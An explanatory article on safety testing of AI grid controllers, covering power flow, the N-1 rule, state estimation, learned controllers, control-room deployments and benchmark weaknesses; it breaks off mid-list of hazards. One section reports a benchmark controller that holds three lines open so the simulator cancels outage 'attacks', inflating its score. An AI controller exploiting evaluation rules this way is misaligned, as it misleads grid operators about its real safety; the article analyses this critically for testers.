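# Testing the safety of AI controllers for power grids: topology changes, communication delay, sensor failure and rare contingencies

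## How grids are controlled and where AI comes in

An electric power grid is the network of lines, transformers and substations that carries electricity from generators to consumers. Its long-distance part, the transmission grid, works at roughly 100,000 to 765,000 volts, and transmission system operators run it from control rooms day and night. Engineers still do most of this work by watching screens, running simulations and drawing on experience. Growing shares of wind and solar power make power flows harder to predict, and operators have begun looking for software that can take over part of the job.

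A controller is a program that chooses actions on the grid or proposes them to a human operator. A learned controller gets its decision rule by being fitted to data or simulation. Other controllers search through options using a physical model of the grid, without any learning. For example, the one in *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (2026) picks actions with the help of a short simulation of what would happen next. Safety testing checks how both kinds behave when lines are out of service, data arrive late, sensors fail or several things break at once.

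### Power flow and its limits

Grid operators cannot send power from a chosen generator to a chosen customer. Van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai explain in *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that electricity spreads over the network according to physical laws, and operators have to keep the result within limits. Every line must stay below its thermal limit, because current heats the metal, and a hot line sags towards the ground or is damaged. Voltage must stay within a safe band, and generation must match consumption.

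An overloaded line takes time to heat up, often several minutes, so it can usually carry somewhat more than its rating for a short while. Voltage varies locally and depends largely on reactive power, the part of the power in an alternating-current grid that moves back and forth between pieces of equipment without delivering energy. A heavily loaded line consumes reactive power, which lowers the voltage at its far end. Frequency is common to the whole interconnected grid, 50 hertz in Europe and 60 in North America. When consumption exceeds generation, the rotating machines slow down and the frequency falls everywhere.

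A line trips when its circuit breakers open and take it out of service. To see the effect, suppose a region in the west sends 600 MW to a city over three parallel lines. Lines A and B can each carry 350 MW, and line C can carry 300 MW. C has twice the reactance (the opposition a line offers to alternating current), so it carries half as much power as A or B. The flows are 240 MW on A, 240 MW on B and 120 MW on C, all well within limits.

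Lightning now strikes A, and A trips. Its 240 MW shifts immediately to the other two lines in a two-to-one ratio, which puts 400 MW on B and 200 MW on C. B is now 50 MW over its limit. Together B and C can carry 650 MW, more than the city needs, but nothing steers the excess from B onto C. If B also trips, C has to carry 600 MW, twice its rating, and the city soon loses its supply. This kind of sequence, in which one outage overloads other elements until they trip too, is called a cascade.

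This arithmetic uses the DC approximation, which leaves out losses and reactive power. B and C pick up two thirds and one third of the lost flow, and these shares are called line outage distribution factors. Operators' software uses such factors to estimate the effects of thousands of outages quickly, and some learned controllers take them as inputs. The factors don't account for voltage, so a full alternating-current calculation is needed before anyone relies on the estimates.

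### The N-1 rule and the actions open to operators

Operators guard against cascades with the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to stay within its limits after the unplanned loss of any single element, such as a line, a transformer or a generator. Each such loss is called a contingency. To check the rule, software removes one element from a model of the grid, recalculates the flows and compares them with the ratings. It then restores the element and repeats the check for the next one. National rules differ on which elements must be checked and on how much overload a line may carry briefly after a loss.

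The example grid passes with everything in service (N-0) but fails N-1. It can securely carry at most 525 MW, because if line A is lost, line B takes two thirds of the total, which at 525 MW is its full rating of 350 MW. Without the N-1 rule, the three lines could carry 875 MW before A and B reached their ratings. The rule therefore leaves 350 MW of capacity unused so that the grid can survive the loss of one line, for example to a lightning strike. Much of the commercial interest in AI controllers comes from the hope of recovering some of that capacity.

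Control-room teams at TenneT, which operates the Dutch high-voltage grid, run security studies continuously. IT Brief UK's *TenneT Netherlands deploys ReFlow for faster grid checks* (2026) describes a new platform that runs standard studies at least ten times faster than before.

When a check fails, the operator can act on a forecast before the overload occurs or wait and act once it does. Renault, in *Trusted-AI for the Energy Transition* (2026), calls these preventive and curative actions. In the example, redispatch means paying western generators to produce 75 MW less and generators near the city to produce 75 MW more, which brings the transfer down to 525 MW. Curtailment cuts the output of wind or solar plants. A 150 MWh battery near the city could instead supply the 75 MW for two hours. Operators can also adjust transformer taps, capacitor banks and the voltage targets of generators.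 These voltage settings do little for an overloaded line, but they matter when heavy flows pull the voltage down.

The remaining actions change the topology, which is how lines, transformers and busbars are connected. An operator can switch a line out or back in. Inside a substation, where equipment connects to two or more parallel busbars, an operator can also open the coupler between them, splitting one node of the network into two. Say A has tripped, and the operator splits the western substation so that 330 MW of generation feeds only B and 270 MW feeds only C. Both lines are now within their ratings, and nobody has had to pay for redispatch. But every earlier contingency result is now out of date. Before the split, losing B would have put all 600 MW on C, whereas now it would cut off the 330 MW feeding B and leave C at 270 MW.

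Topology changes cost almost nothing, but Renault identifies the number of possible changes as the obstacle. A substation with two busbars and six connections allows 32 different arrangements. Nine such substations allow about 35 trillion combinations, or about 2.5 million if at most three may depart from the standard arrangement. Van der Sar and colleagues note that conventional optimisation struggles at this scale, and that many methods treat the problem as a single snapshot although the operator makes a sequence of decisions over a day. These limitations are the main argument for trying learned controllers here.

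### Timescales and what each relies on

Grid control is a stack of separate systems, each with its own speed. The figures below are typical ones, and individual grids differ.

| Task | Time available | Measurements | Communication link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection: disconnecting a faulted line | Tens of milliseconds, usually about 100 at most | Current and voltage at the ends of the line | None, or a dedicated channel between the two ends |
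| Damping: calming power swings between groups of generators | Swings last from about half a second to ten seconds | Speed or power at the generator; phasor measurements in wide-area schemes | None, or a fast phasor network |
| Primary frequency control: first response to a lost generator | Seconds, with full response in about 30 | Frequency at the generator or battery | None |
| Secondary frequency control: restoring 50 or 60 hertz | Up to several minutes | Frequency, and flows to neighbouring grids | Control centre to power plants, every few seconds |
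| Congestion and slow voltage control | Minutes to hours | Estimated state of the whole grid, and forecasts | Control centre to substations and plants |

The fastest functions depend least on communication, because engineers designed them to keep working when a telecom link fails. Protection finishes acting before the control room receives any data, so a congestion controller cannot prevent the first trip in a cascade. The controller can only influence the state of the grid before the trip and what happens in the minutes after it.

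Researchers have tried learned controllers for several of the tasks in this table. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, Idaho National Laboratory, 2025) mentions studies of secondary frequency control, battery dispatch and network switching. Grid2Op, the best-known simulator for network switching, uses five-minute time steps, so its results are relevant to congestion but hardly at all to the faster tasks.

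### One measurement in, one command out

To measure the flow on line B, instrument transformers at the western substation scale the current and voltage down to levels that electronics can handle, and a measuring device converts them into a number in megawatts. A remote terminal unit, the substation's communication computer, stores the latest value. The control centre's SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system retrieves that value, typically every two to ten seconds. SCADA also collects the open or closed position of every breaker. Many SCADA values are timestamped only on arrival, so two numbers on the same screen may describe moments several seconds apart.

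A phasor measurement unit (PMU) measures the magnitude and phase angle of voltage and current, commonly 30 to 60 times a second, and stamps each report with satellite time. The timestamps let operators match readings from substations hundreds of kilometres apart and see swings between regions.

Raw readings are inconsistent, so the next step is state estimation. Software first works out the present topology from the breaker positions, then finds the voltages and angles *x* that best fit all the measurements by minimising the sum of ((*z* − *h*(*x*))/σ)². Here *z* is a reading, *h*(*x*) is the value the grid model gives for it, and σ is the usual error of that meter. Suppose one meter on B reads 396 MW with a usual error of 3 MW, and another reads 408 MW with a usual error of 6 MW. The first counts four times as much as the second, so the estimate is 398.4 MW. A real estimator does this for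 thousands of readings at once and discards those that fit badly. If a breaker position is wrong, the software fits even accurate readings to the wrong topology.

The estimator's result goes to the contingency check, the operator's screens and the controller, and it is older than it looks. If measurements are scanned every four seconds and take one second to arrive, and the estimator starts once a minute and takes five seconds to compute, the first consistent picture of the grid can come 70 seconds after line A trips. Alarms reach the operator within a few seconds, but an alarm gives only one fact, and the operator has to guess the rest of the grid's state.

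Suppose the controller now proposes opening the busbar coupler and the operator agrees. The control centre sends a message selecting the coupler's breaker, and the remote terminal unit confirms that it has the right one. The control centre then sends a second message to open it. Unless local interlocks block the operation, the breaker opens, its contacts signal the new position, and the control centre receives that position at the next scan. All of this takes seconds. Redispatch is slower because a power plant has to change its output. At 5 to 10 MW a minute, the 75 MW change in the example takes between 7.5 and 15 minutes.

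### Reinforcement learning and imitation learning

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. At each step it receives the state of the grid, takes an action and gets a numerical reward defined by the designer, for example high when all lines are well below their limits and zero after a blackout. The rule that maps states to actions is called the policy, and is now usually a neural network. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected discounted sum of rewards, *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is slightly below one. With γ = 0.99 and five-minute steps, a reward one hour ahead counts 89% as much as one now, and a reward a day ahead counts less than 6% as much, so the trained policy will accept a large loss of security tomorrow for a small gain today. Training takes place in a simulator because trial and error on a real grid could cause blackouts.

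Imitation learning trains a neural network to copy an expert, which may be a human operator or a slow but thorough search program. The training examples are pairs of grid states and the actions the expert chose. *Imitation Learning for Intra-Day Power Grid Operation through Topology Actions* (2024) applies this to switching. The approach is attractive because the network answers in milliseconds, while the search may need minutes. However, the examples cover only situations the expert got into, so a small mistake by the network can lead to a situation that no example covers, where another mistake is more likely. Designers often train a network by imitation first, to give reinforcement learning a sensible starting point.

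### AI in control rooms in 2025 and 2026

Forecasting is the most established use of AI in grid operation. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes two tools in service at the Texas grid operator, which manages about 90% of the state's load. One predicts how much charge batteries will hold, and the other predicts how much power large flexible consumers will draw. Both update hourly and forecast the next two hours in five-minute steps and the next day and week in hourly steps. The main forecast averages the results of seven kinds of statistical model, and a separate neural network adds forecasts for some extreme weather. A wrong forecast does harm only if somebody bases a decision on it, which is one reason this use spread first. ERCOT says it has adopted AI slowly, partly because engineers find the models hard to interpret.

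The best-documented case of software advising grid operators is GridOptions at TenneT, which Viebahn, Kop and colleagues describe in *GridOptions Tool*. It covers nine substations in a congested part of the 110,000-volt grid and runs the evening before the day it plans for. The software calculates N-0 and N-1 flows for the permitted topologies with the DC approximation, assembles schedules for the day that trade off line loading against the amount of switching, and passes 20 to 30 of them to a full alternating-current check. Simple schedules often cut the loading of congested lines by 10 to 20%, but the paper doesn't say how often, because it leaves the analysis over many congested days for another article. The first deployed version only evaluates a fixed shortlist of schedules each day, which the team revises about once a month, because the full search took too long and unfamiliar plans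 every morning would have overwhelmed the operators.

GridOptions is an optimiser with no learned decision rule, though the literature generally classifies it as AI. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025), Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, several of them from TenneT and the French operator RTE, write that the tool leaves the human in full control and that the use of such tools in control rooms is "still in its infancy". They want its uncertainty and robustness measured before anyone tries a more autonomous mode.

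Other operators are at a similar stage. NESO, the system operator in Great Britain, counts 13 transmission operators in Europe, Asia and the United States that use partly developed topology optimisation. It reports savings of up to $100 million but still describes the technology as early-stage. The California grid operator CAISO was piloting an assistant for outage reports in 2025, according to Stewart and colleagues. In March 2026, the American research institute EPRI publicly demonstrated a language-model assistant for grid alarms in its *View from the TOP Webinar Series 2026* (2026). The assistant had recently begun to suggest basic actions, but this was not a control-room deployment.

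AI already acts automatically on at least one national grid. Between January and May 2025, the Swiss transmission operator Swissgrid began using its "Optimizer Autopilot" in live operation. According to Steiner's *Artificial intelligence in grid operations*, the software predicts the gap between generation and consumption, selects the cheapest offers of balancing power and activates them without waiting for approval. Operators had been sceptical of the earlier advisory version and hardly used it. The account comes from Swissgrid's own communications staff and doesn't describe the method or what happens when an input fails. Mistakes are also less serious here than in switching, because a poor choice of balancing power costs money and can shift the frequency slightly, but other reserves can correct it.

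Stewart and colleagues add an example from local distribution, where Entergy Louisiana uses smart-meter data to find transformers close to failure. They cite a report of 536 prevented outages and more than 48,000 avoided outage minutes, or about 90 minutes per outage. They class this as closed-loop optimisation, but much of the benefit seems to come from crews replacing transformers before they fail, which is closer to maintenance planning than to control.

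Accountability problems hold back wider use. Wilden, in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand* (2026), quotes an expert who thinks most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. This is a nuisance in forecasting, but if a program opened breakers, investigators would have no way to establish why a line was out. None of these deployments lets a learned controller switch transmission equipment on its own, and the reputation of such controllers rests almost entirely on results from simulators.

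## Why recorded data and idealised simulation are weak evidence

Before a grid controller is connected to real equipment, its developers usually have evidence from records of past operation, simulators, or both. The records describe a real grid, but they do not show how it would react to the new controller. A simulated grid does react, but only according to the physics and accidents its designers programmed.

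### What operators' records leave out

A control room's archive, which researchers call an offline dataset, records the state of the grid every few seconds or minutes and the actions the operators took. Suppose it shows that line A tripped at 14:00, that operators moved 75 MW of generation, and that line B was back within its rating at 14:15. A new controller, given the state at 14:00, proposes splitting the western substation instead. The next recorded state reflects the operators' redispatch, so the archive cannot show what the split would have done.

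Developers can instead score how often the controller agrees with the operators. But a day has 288 five-minute steps, and if the operators act in three of them, a program that never acts agrees with them 99% of the time. A controller that disagrees with the operators isn't necessarily wrong, either. *MARL2Grid-TR* (Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2026) argues that topology control lacks reliable expert demonstrations because operators cannot solve the problem optimally at scale. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) adds that operators choose topologies by hand from past practice. An archive therefore covers a small set of familiar topologies, and a controller is most interesting and most risky when it proposes others.

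Operators also keep the grid away from the conditions a safety test most needs. On a normal day they follow the N-1 rule and limit the transfer in the three-line example to 525 MW, so losing line A overloads nothing. Most trips in the archive are therefore followed by no overload. If a controller let the transfer rise to 600 MW, the same trip would overload line B, and the archive may contain few or no examples of that. Even if ten trips in a year each caused a 15-minute overload, only 30 of the year's 105,120 five-minute records (about 0.03%) would show one, and in those the operators would already be responding.

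### Estimating a controller's value from old decisions

Statisticians do have a way to judge one policy from records that another policy produced, called off-policy evaluation. Its basic tool is importance sampling, which gives more weight to recorded sequences that the new policy would have been likely to produce. Let μ(*a*|*s*) be the probability that the operators choose action *a* in state *s*, let π(*a*|*s*) be the same probability for the new controller, and let *G*ᵢ be the total reward in recorded sequence *i*. From *n* sequences, the estimate of the controller's value is

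V̂ = (1/*n*) Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*G*ᵢ, with *w*ᵢ = ∏ₜ π(*a*ₜ|*s*ₜ) / μ(*a*ₜ|*s*ₜ),

where the product runs over the steps *t* of sequence *i*. The attraction is that nobody needs a model of the grid. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of the action probabilities and the probabilities that the grid moves from each state to the next. The grid's own probabilities are the same whoever is in charge, so they cancel in the ratio.

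Reweighting recorded data can work well for a single decision. Suppose operators faced the same congestion on 100 evenings. They redispatched on 80 evenings and split a substation on 20, and the grid stayed within limits on 15 of those 20. A new controller would split the substation every time. The redispatch evenings therefore get a weight of zero and the split evenings a weight of 1/0.2 = 5, so the estimated chance of staying within limits is 15 × 5/100, or 75%.

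Suppose a deterministic controller, which always picks the same action in the same state, makes 20 decisions, one every five minutes, and that operators choose the same action as the controller with probability 0.5 at each step. A recorded sequence counts only if it matches the controller at all 20 steps, because a single mismatch multiplies its weight by zero. The chance of a full match is 0.5²⁰, or one in 1,048,576. Each sequence lasts 100 minutes, so about 200 years of non-overlapping records would contain one usable sequence on average.

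Even with exactly 1,048,576 records, the estimate would be close to worthless. Each matching sequence gets a weight of 1,048,576. Suppose the reward is 1 when the grid stays within limits and 0 otherwise, and the controller is perfect. There is a 37% chance that no sequence matches and the estimate is 0, and a 26% chance that two or more match and the estimate is at least 2, which is impossible for a probability. The analyst has one archive, but the formula is right only on average across many hypothetical ones.

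The usable recorded sequences come mostly from quiet hours, when there was nothing to decide. The operators and the controller both do nothing most of the time, so the probability that their actions match at a given step may be far higher than 0.5. At 0.99 per step, 82% of 20-step sequences are usable. But a sequence with five real decisions, each matching half the time, has only a 3% chance of being usable, even if the other 15 steps match perfectly.

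Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights, which keeps the estimate within the range of the recorded outcomes. If only one recorded sequence matches, though, the estimate is just the outcome of that sequence. Doubly robust methods add a fitted model of the grid and use the records to correct it. Neither method can show what would have happened after actions the operators never took. If a written instruction forbids a certain split, the probability μ that operators choose it is zero, and any estimate of its outcome from the archive has to rely on a model.

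Control rooms don't log μ either, so an analyst has to infer it from the same archive. The inference goes wrong when operators acted on information the archive omits, such as a phone call about an approaching storm. If they split the substation only on evenings when a forecaster had warned them, the 75% in the example reflects the effects of both the storms and the splitting.

### What recorded data can still show

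Recorded data is well suited to testing properties of a controller that don't depend on how the grid responds to it. Engineers can feed the controller a year of raw measurements and check whether it crashes, how long it takes to produce an output, how many switching operations a day it would command and whether any of them would open a breaker that is out for maintenance. They can check forecasts the same way, because tomorrow's wind doesn't depend on what the controller does today.

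Recorded states also make good starting points for calculation. An engineer can take the state at 14:00, apply the proposed split in a power-flow program and look for overloads. The result comes from a model, but the starting conditions occurred on the grid. One proposal that breaks a limit is enough to send the controller back for repair. A year of recorded states with no such proposal is weaker evidence that the controller is safe, since it covers only the states that operators allowed the grid to enter.

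Recorded data may be most valuable for testing the simulator. Engineers can simulate a real disturbance, including the actions operators took, and compare the simulated flows, voltages and frequency with the measured ones. If the two disagree, tests of a new controller in that simulator are weak evidence of how it would handle that type of disturbance.

### What the common simulators model

Grid2Op, RTE's open-source simulator, allows closed-loop tests, in which the controller's actions change the state it receives next. This is an advance on replaying recorded data. RL2Grid uses Grid2Op to define 39 standard tasks on grids of 14, 36 and 118 substations, with month-long episodes. MARL2Grid-TR divides the same grids among several learned controllers, each of which can observe the whole grid or only its own area.

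Marchesini and colleagues describe one step of the multi-agent version as follows. The simulator first triggers any random outages. The controllers then act, scheduled maintenance takes effect, and a solver calculates the new alternating-current power flow. If part of the grid is cut off or demand goes unmet, the episode ends. Otherwise the simulator checks for overloaded lines, disconnects those that have been overloaded for too long, and passes the results to the controllers. The table compares these tasks with conditions in a real control room.

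| Aspect | Grid2Op tasks in RL2Grid and MARL2Grid-TR | Missing from the standard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Power flow | Full alternating-current solution every five minutes | Everything between one steady state and the next, including fast transients and inverter behaviour |
| Protection | A line trips after two or three overloaded steps | Detailed relay behaviour, including relays that trip wrongly |
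| Generators | Output limits and ramp rates | Frequency response to a sudden imbalance |
| Switching | Waiting times between operations | Substations where some equipment cannot connect to every busbar |
| Outages | Maintenance and, on some grids, random line losses | A check of every single loss, as the N-1 rule demands |
| Measurements | Exact values for the whole grid or one area | Meter errors, missing readings, wrong breaker positions |
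| Timing | An action takes effect in the step in which the controller chooses it | Old data, slow commands, lost messages |
| Load and generation | Realistic but synthetic time series | Real records, and loads that react to voltage |

Much of the third column comes from the developers themselves. Marchesini and colleagues write that MARL2Grid-TR omits fast transients, detailed inverter and protection dynamics, and some limits on actions, and they want explicit N-1 security added. *RL2Grid* lists its synthetic data, small grids and modelling of outages as random events as gaps. Transmission operators manage hundreds or thousands of buses, while the largest task has 118 substations.

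The missing dynamics matter because protection clears a fault in a tenth of a second, and a five-minute step is about 3,000 times as long. The solver assumes that the grid settles after every change and calculates where it settles. A switching action that set off a growing power swing would look fine as long as a steady state existed for the grid after the switch. When the solver finds no steady state, the simulator ends the episode, which shows that something went badly wrong but not the order of events.

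Partial observation does not test whether a controller can handle bad data. In the 118-substation grid, the full state has 4,460 numbers, and a controller for one area sees between 61 and 431 of them in the switching tasks. This restriction is realistic, because neighbouring control centres do have limited views of each other. But the numbers each controller sees come directly from the solver, so it never encounters a faulty reading in training.

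The rules for when an overloaded line trips also vary between simulation set-ups. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Power Network Topology Control* (Manczak, Viebahn and van Hoof, 2023) used a version of Grid2Op in which any line above 150% of its rating trips at once. The 2026 competition benchmark AI4RealNet trips a line immediately only above 200%, and would let a line at 180% run for up to three steps, or 15 minutes. A controller that needs ten minutes to relieve that 180% overload would fail in the first set-up and succeed in the second, with the same grid and the same action.

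Scores shift just as much with how the task is set up. They usually measure survival, the share of an episode that passes before the grid collapses. In *RL2Grid*, PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, survives for 74% of the episode on the 14-substation grid, and for 99% when a simple rule makes it do nothing while all lines are below 95% of their limits. In *MARL2Grid-TR*, a PPO controller with a full view of a 14-substation grid survives for 38%. The higher figures come from a task with only 50 switching actions, which the developers chose by simulating actions for 72 hours and keeping those with the best survival. This selection is a sensible way to make a hard problem approachable, but it also accounts for a good part of the score.

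An average survival figure omits what an operator would most want to know, including how often the grid collapses. The best average survival on the 14-substation switching task in MARL2Grid-TR is 79%, against 18% for doing nothing. That could mean that every 28-day episode ends in collapse after about 22 days, or that four in five run to the end and the rest collapse immediately. The average also doesn't show whether the grid was secure along the way. The three-line grid carrying 600 MW would survive a whole simulated month if no line tripped, even though it would break the N-1 rule at every step.

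Newer benchmarks fix some of these problems. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *PowerZooJax* that earlier benchmarks often lack fixed test protocols and a proper count of violations. Their transmission task records line overloads and reserve power shortages separately from the reward, so a good total reward cannot mask the violations of a low-cost but unsafe controller. The simulation runs entirely on graphics processors, which makes it practical to test many more conditions; the experiments in MARL2Grid-TR took about 120,000 processor hours. In exchange, it gives up some physical detail. The transmission task uses half-hour steps and the DC approximation, so voltage problems cannot appear in it.

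### Outages that keep the task feasible

How a simulator generates outages matters as much as how it calculates power flows. The 2023 study by Manczak and colleagues is a useful historical example because it states its outage rule in full. The grid has 14 substations and 20 lines. Twice a day, the simulator disconnects one line, chosen at random with equal probability, and reconnects it after exactly four hours. Only the lines between five pairs of substations can fail, a restriction Manczak and colleagues imposed "to make the grid operation feasible".

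This rule makes some line failures much more frequent than on a real grid and leaves out other failures entirely. The simulated grid has a line out for eight hours a day, and each of the five lines fails about 11 times in a 28-day episode, far more often than most real transmission lines. The other 15 lines never fail, two lines never fail together, and no generator is ever lost. Repairs always take 48 steps, a regularity that a learned controller can learn to rely on.

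A safety assessment needs to include outages that no controller can survive, because an operator has to know which outages the controller cannot handle and what it does when one occurs. Many tests would give the same survival score to a controller that makes a blackout worse and one that hands over to a human in good time. Leaving these outages out is reasonable when the aim is only to compare controllers. The controllers in the study could only rearrange substations, which may not be enough to prevent a blackout after some outages. If every controller fails whenever a certain line is lost, including that line adds noise to the comparison and no information.

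Even under this mild rule, in which five lines fail on a fixed pattern, the learned controllers needed five to ten times as many training episodes as they did without outages, and levelled off at about half the average return. Results without outages are therefore a poor guide to results with them, and results under one outage rule may be a poor guide to results under another.

### Loads that vanish in a disturbance

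In the simulated scenarios of Manczak and colleagues, consumers draw power according to a schedule fixed in advance, whatever happens to the voltage. Data centres have made this assumption harder to defend.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees the reliability of the continent's high-voltage grids, issued an alert about large loads in September 2025 and then reviewed what grid companies knew about them. SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers’ electricity demand* reports that, of the roughly 33,282 MW of operating data-centre load NERC evaluated, grid models could not predict how about 25,504 MW, or 77%, would behave in a disturbance. The figure applies only to the load in that review. NERC followed up in May 2026 with its highest level of alert, and its *Large Loads Action Plan* (2026) aims for a binding reliability standard by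 December.

On 22 July 2026, a fault hit a 230,000-volt line in Northern Virginia, and many data centres switched to their own backup supplies. About 3,000 MW of demand left the grid and the frequency jumped, according to Henry in *Large Load Risk*. A similar loss of around 1,500 MW had occurred in 2024. NERC, quoted by the American Public Power Association, compared that event to a large nuclear plant starting up immediately and without warning. Bauer (2025), in *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts*, points to the voltage sensitivity of data centres and to the "3 strikes" logic in their protection, under which equipment rides through one or two brief voltage dips and disconnects at the third. Three dips can occur within seconds, which is much shorter than a single Grid2Op step.

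In the three-line example, suppose data centres account for 200 MW of the city's 600 MW and disconnect when lightning strikes A. A simulator with fixed loads still shows B overloaded, so a controller trained on it prepares for an overload. On the real grid, the remaining 400 MW splits into 267 MW on B and 133 MW on C, and neither line is overloaded. Instead, a 200 MW surplus pushes up frequency and voltage, a situation unlike any in the controller's training.

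NERC's figure is about the models that grid companies use, which are generally far more detailed than those in reinforcement learning benchmarks. NERC's *Industry Recommendation* says that accurate, validated models of large loads, especially dynamic models, are critical for reliable operation. Replacing Grid2Op with an industrial simulator would therefore add the missing physics, but it would not show whether the simulated loads behave like real ones.

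### A high score on avoided outages

*A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (November 2026) is the clearest recent example of a benchmark result that needs careful reading. Its search-based controller uses approximations and optimisation to find promising actions, simulates each one ten minutes ahead, and picks the one with the lowest predicted cost. In the final test of the AI4RealNet challenge, it completed 189 of 208 simulated weeks (91%) on a grid with 118 substations.

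The challenge includes unannounced outages, which its designers call attacks. The 22 attackable lines are divided among three regions, each with a hidden attack schedule. On average, attacks are 32 hours apart and last two hours. When an attack is due, the simulator picks a line in the region, and the most heavily loaded line is four times as likely to be picked as the least loaded. But if any attackable line in the region is already out of service, the simulator cancels the attack. It keeps cancelling scheduled attacks until the line returns to service or no attacks remain.

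The controller takes advantage of this. In each of the three regions, its designers chose one attackable line whose loss does little harm. When loading is low enough, the controller opens all three lines and keeps them open, which prevents new attacks from starting. It does not simulate this action first, although it simulates most others.

*A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* measures the effect by running the controller with and without this feature on the same 764 local scenarios.

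| | Lines held open | Opening switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that took place | 62 | 2,378 |
| Attacks per run | 0.08 | 3.1 |
| Runs completed | 706 (92%) | 679 (89%) |

The feature removed 97% of the attacks and added 27 completed runs. The controller completed 60 scenarios only with the feature and 33 only without it, so opening the lines also has a drawback. The difference between these two counts is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007).

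The authors write that the attack counts measure exposure and do not show how well the controller withstands an attack. The 62 attacks occurred in at most 62 runs, so at least 702 of the 764 simulated weeks had no unannounced outage. Completing those weeks is some evidence that the controller can handle congestion and scheduled outages, but it is no evidence about attacks. Measuring that would require the share of attacks after which the grid stayed within its limits, which can't be worked out from the 706 completed runs or the 62 attacks. The submitted controller used the same feature in the final test, so its 189 completions should be read with the same caution.

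The feature could do harm on a real grid. Suppose an operator of the three-line grid held line C open to protect the other two. A and B would carry 300 MW each, comfortably within their ratings, and under the benchmark's rule neither could now fail. On a real grid, lightning could still disable A, which would shift all 600 MW to B and load it to 171% of its rating. With C in service, the same strike would load B to 114%, and the operator would have some minutes to respond. The authors also acknowledge this problem, noting that an attacker free to choose another line could exploit the lost redundancy.

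The rule distorts the results so much that a reference controller that does nothing completed 152 runs, while one that only reconnects lines after an outage completed 92. Any operator would consider reconnecting lines good practice, but under this protocol it is a handicap because it opens the line's region to attack again. The controller that reconnects lines met 3,513 attacks, compared with 1,226 for the one that does nothing.

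The score is also limited as evidence of safety because it did not reveal an error in how the controller ran on the challenge platform. The controller calculated its sensitivity factors, the numbers that predict how flows shift, from an object that the platform never updated, so they kept their values for the initial topology throughout. It still completed 91% of the final scenarios, presumably because it checks most proposals by simulation before acting on them. A test of topology tracking would have caught the error.

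The check depends on the controller's forward model, which uses full power-flow calculations and the overload rule but leaves out the attacks. In the benchmark, that model is close to the grid it predicts. Results for one of the controller's optimisation programs show how much the screening matters. Run alone, the program completed only 70 of the 764 scenarios, mostly because it proposed infeasible changes to generators. Inside the controller, where simulation screens its proposals, removing it reduced the number of completed runs by 75. The screening has not been tested with a flawed model of a real grid.

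The team had not seen the 208 final scenarios, which the organisers kept separate from the 208 it had used to compare 14 variants of the controller. This guards against tuning to particular weeks of weather and demand, but not against tuning to the grid and the attack rule, which stayed the same. The controller carries a library of 907 substation arrangements and a special record of 246 arrangements of a single substation, all for coping with the loss of one particular line. Manczak and colleagues observed in 2023 that successful competition entries often relied on hard-coded sets of topologies. Such preparation is legitimate, and human operators do the same for their own grids, but it provides little evidence of how the controller would handle topologies outside the library.

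### What benchmarks are good for

Defenders of these benchmarks can reply that nobody built them as safety tests. Marchesini and colleagues created RL2Grid because competition entries used different inputs, action sets and time series, so they could not be compared fairly. The team calls RL2Grid a first step and says that deployment needs more realistic environments. *MARL2Grid-TR* states that agents trained on the benchmark cannot be deployed directly, and suggests offline simulation, shadow operation and safety filters before wider use.

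This reply is largely right. A simulator can run the same week twice with a single component changed, which is impossible on a real grid. This allowed the AI4RealNet study to attribute 27 completed runs to the opening of lines, and it lets readers see that the gain came with fewer attacks. Without a controlled benchmark, a good overall score would have hidden the effect. The mistake is to take the score out of the comparison and present it as a probability that the controller is safe.

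Failure in these simulators is also more informative than success. The method that reached 79% on the small grid failed at switching when tested on the 118-substation grid, even with exact measurements and no delay, and it would probably not do better with worse data. There are exceptions, because the benchmarks are stricter than reality in some ways. They trip lines automatically after an overload that real operators would try hard to prevent, and some of them produce outages far more often than weather does. A controller can fail for reasons that would not arise in practice, so a tester should look at how it failed before rejecting it.

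Some of the weaknesses are easy to fix. A tester could change the AI4RealNet rule so that an open line no longer cancels attacks, rerun the 764 scenarios, and report how often the grid stayed within limits after each outage. AI4RealNet also proposes opponents that adapt their timing and targets to do the most damage. Delay and meter faults take more work, since the tester must first decide how large and how frequent they should be. Testing protection and fast dynamics requires a different kind of simulator, and eventually hardware-in-the-loop tests, which connect real control equipment to a grid simulated in real time.

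## Deciding what must be shown before testing starts

Testers can avoid much of the confusion around benchmark scores by writing down, before testing, the claim they want to check. "The controller is safe" is too vague for any test to disprove. A usable claim states the conditions in which the controller may act, the harm it must avoid and how often it may fail. For example, a claim might say that on a particular grid, with at most three lines out and data no older than 90 seconds, at most one in 1,000 proposed actions creates or worsens an overload.

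A team must state its safety claim before testing starts, because people are tempted to adjust the claim once they see the results. They can raise the overload limit from 100% to 105%, or drop the worst scenarios as unrealistic, and each change may look reasonable on its own.

### A running example and its hazards

The example here is an invented controller for a test grid with 118 buses (the nodes where lines, generators and consumers connect) and 186 lines. Every five minutes it reads the state estimate and proposes switching, redispatch, both or nothing. At first it only gives advice, and an operator approves or rejects each proposal. Later it sends commands to substations and power plants itself. It proposes about ten actions a day, or about 3,650 a year.

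Engineers begin with a list of hazards, meaning conditions that could lead to injury, damage or loss of supply. One established technique, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, takes each command a controller can give and considers what happens if the command is missing, harmful, badly timed, or too short or too long. For the 118-bus controller this leads to six hazards:

- Overload left standing: the controller does too little, and a line stays above its rating until it sags or trips.
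- Harmful switching: the controller opens a line or splits a substation and overloads another line, or leaves the grid unable to survive the next loss.
- Voltage collapse: heavily loaded lines pull the voltage down, so they need more current to deliver the same power, and the voltage falls further.
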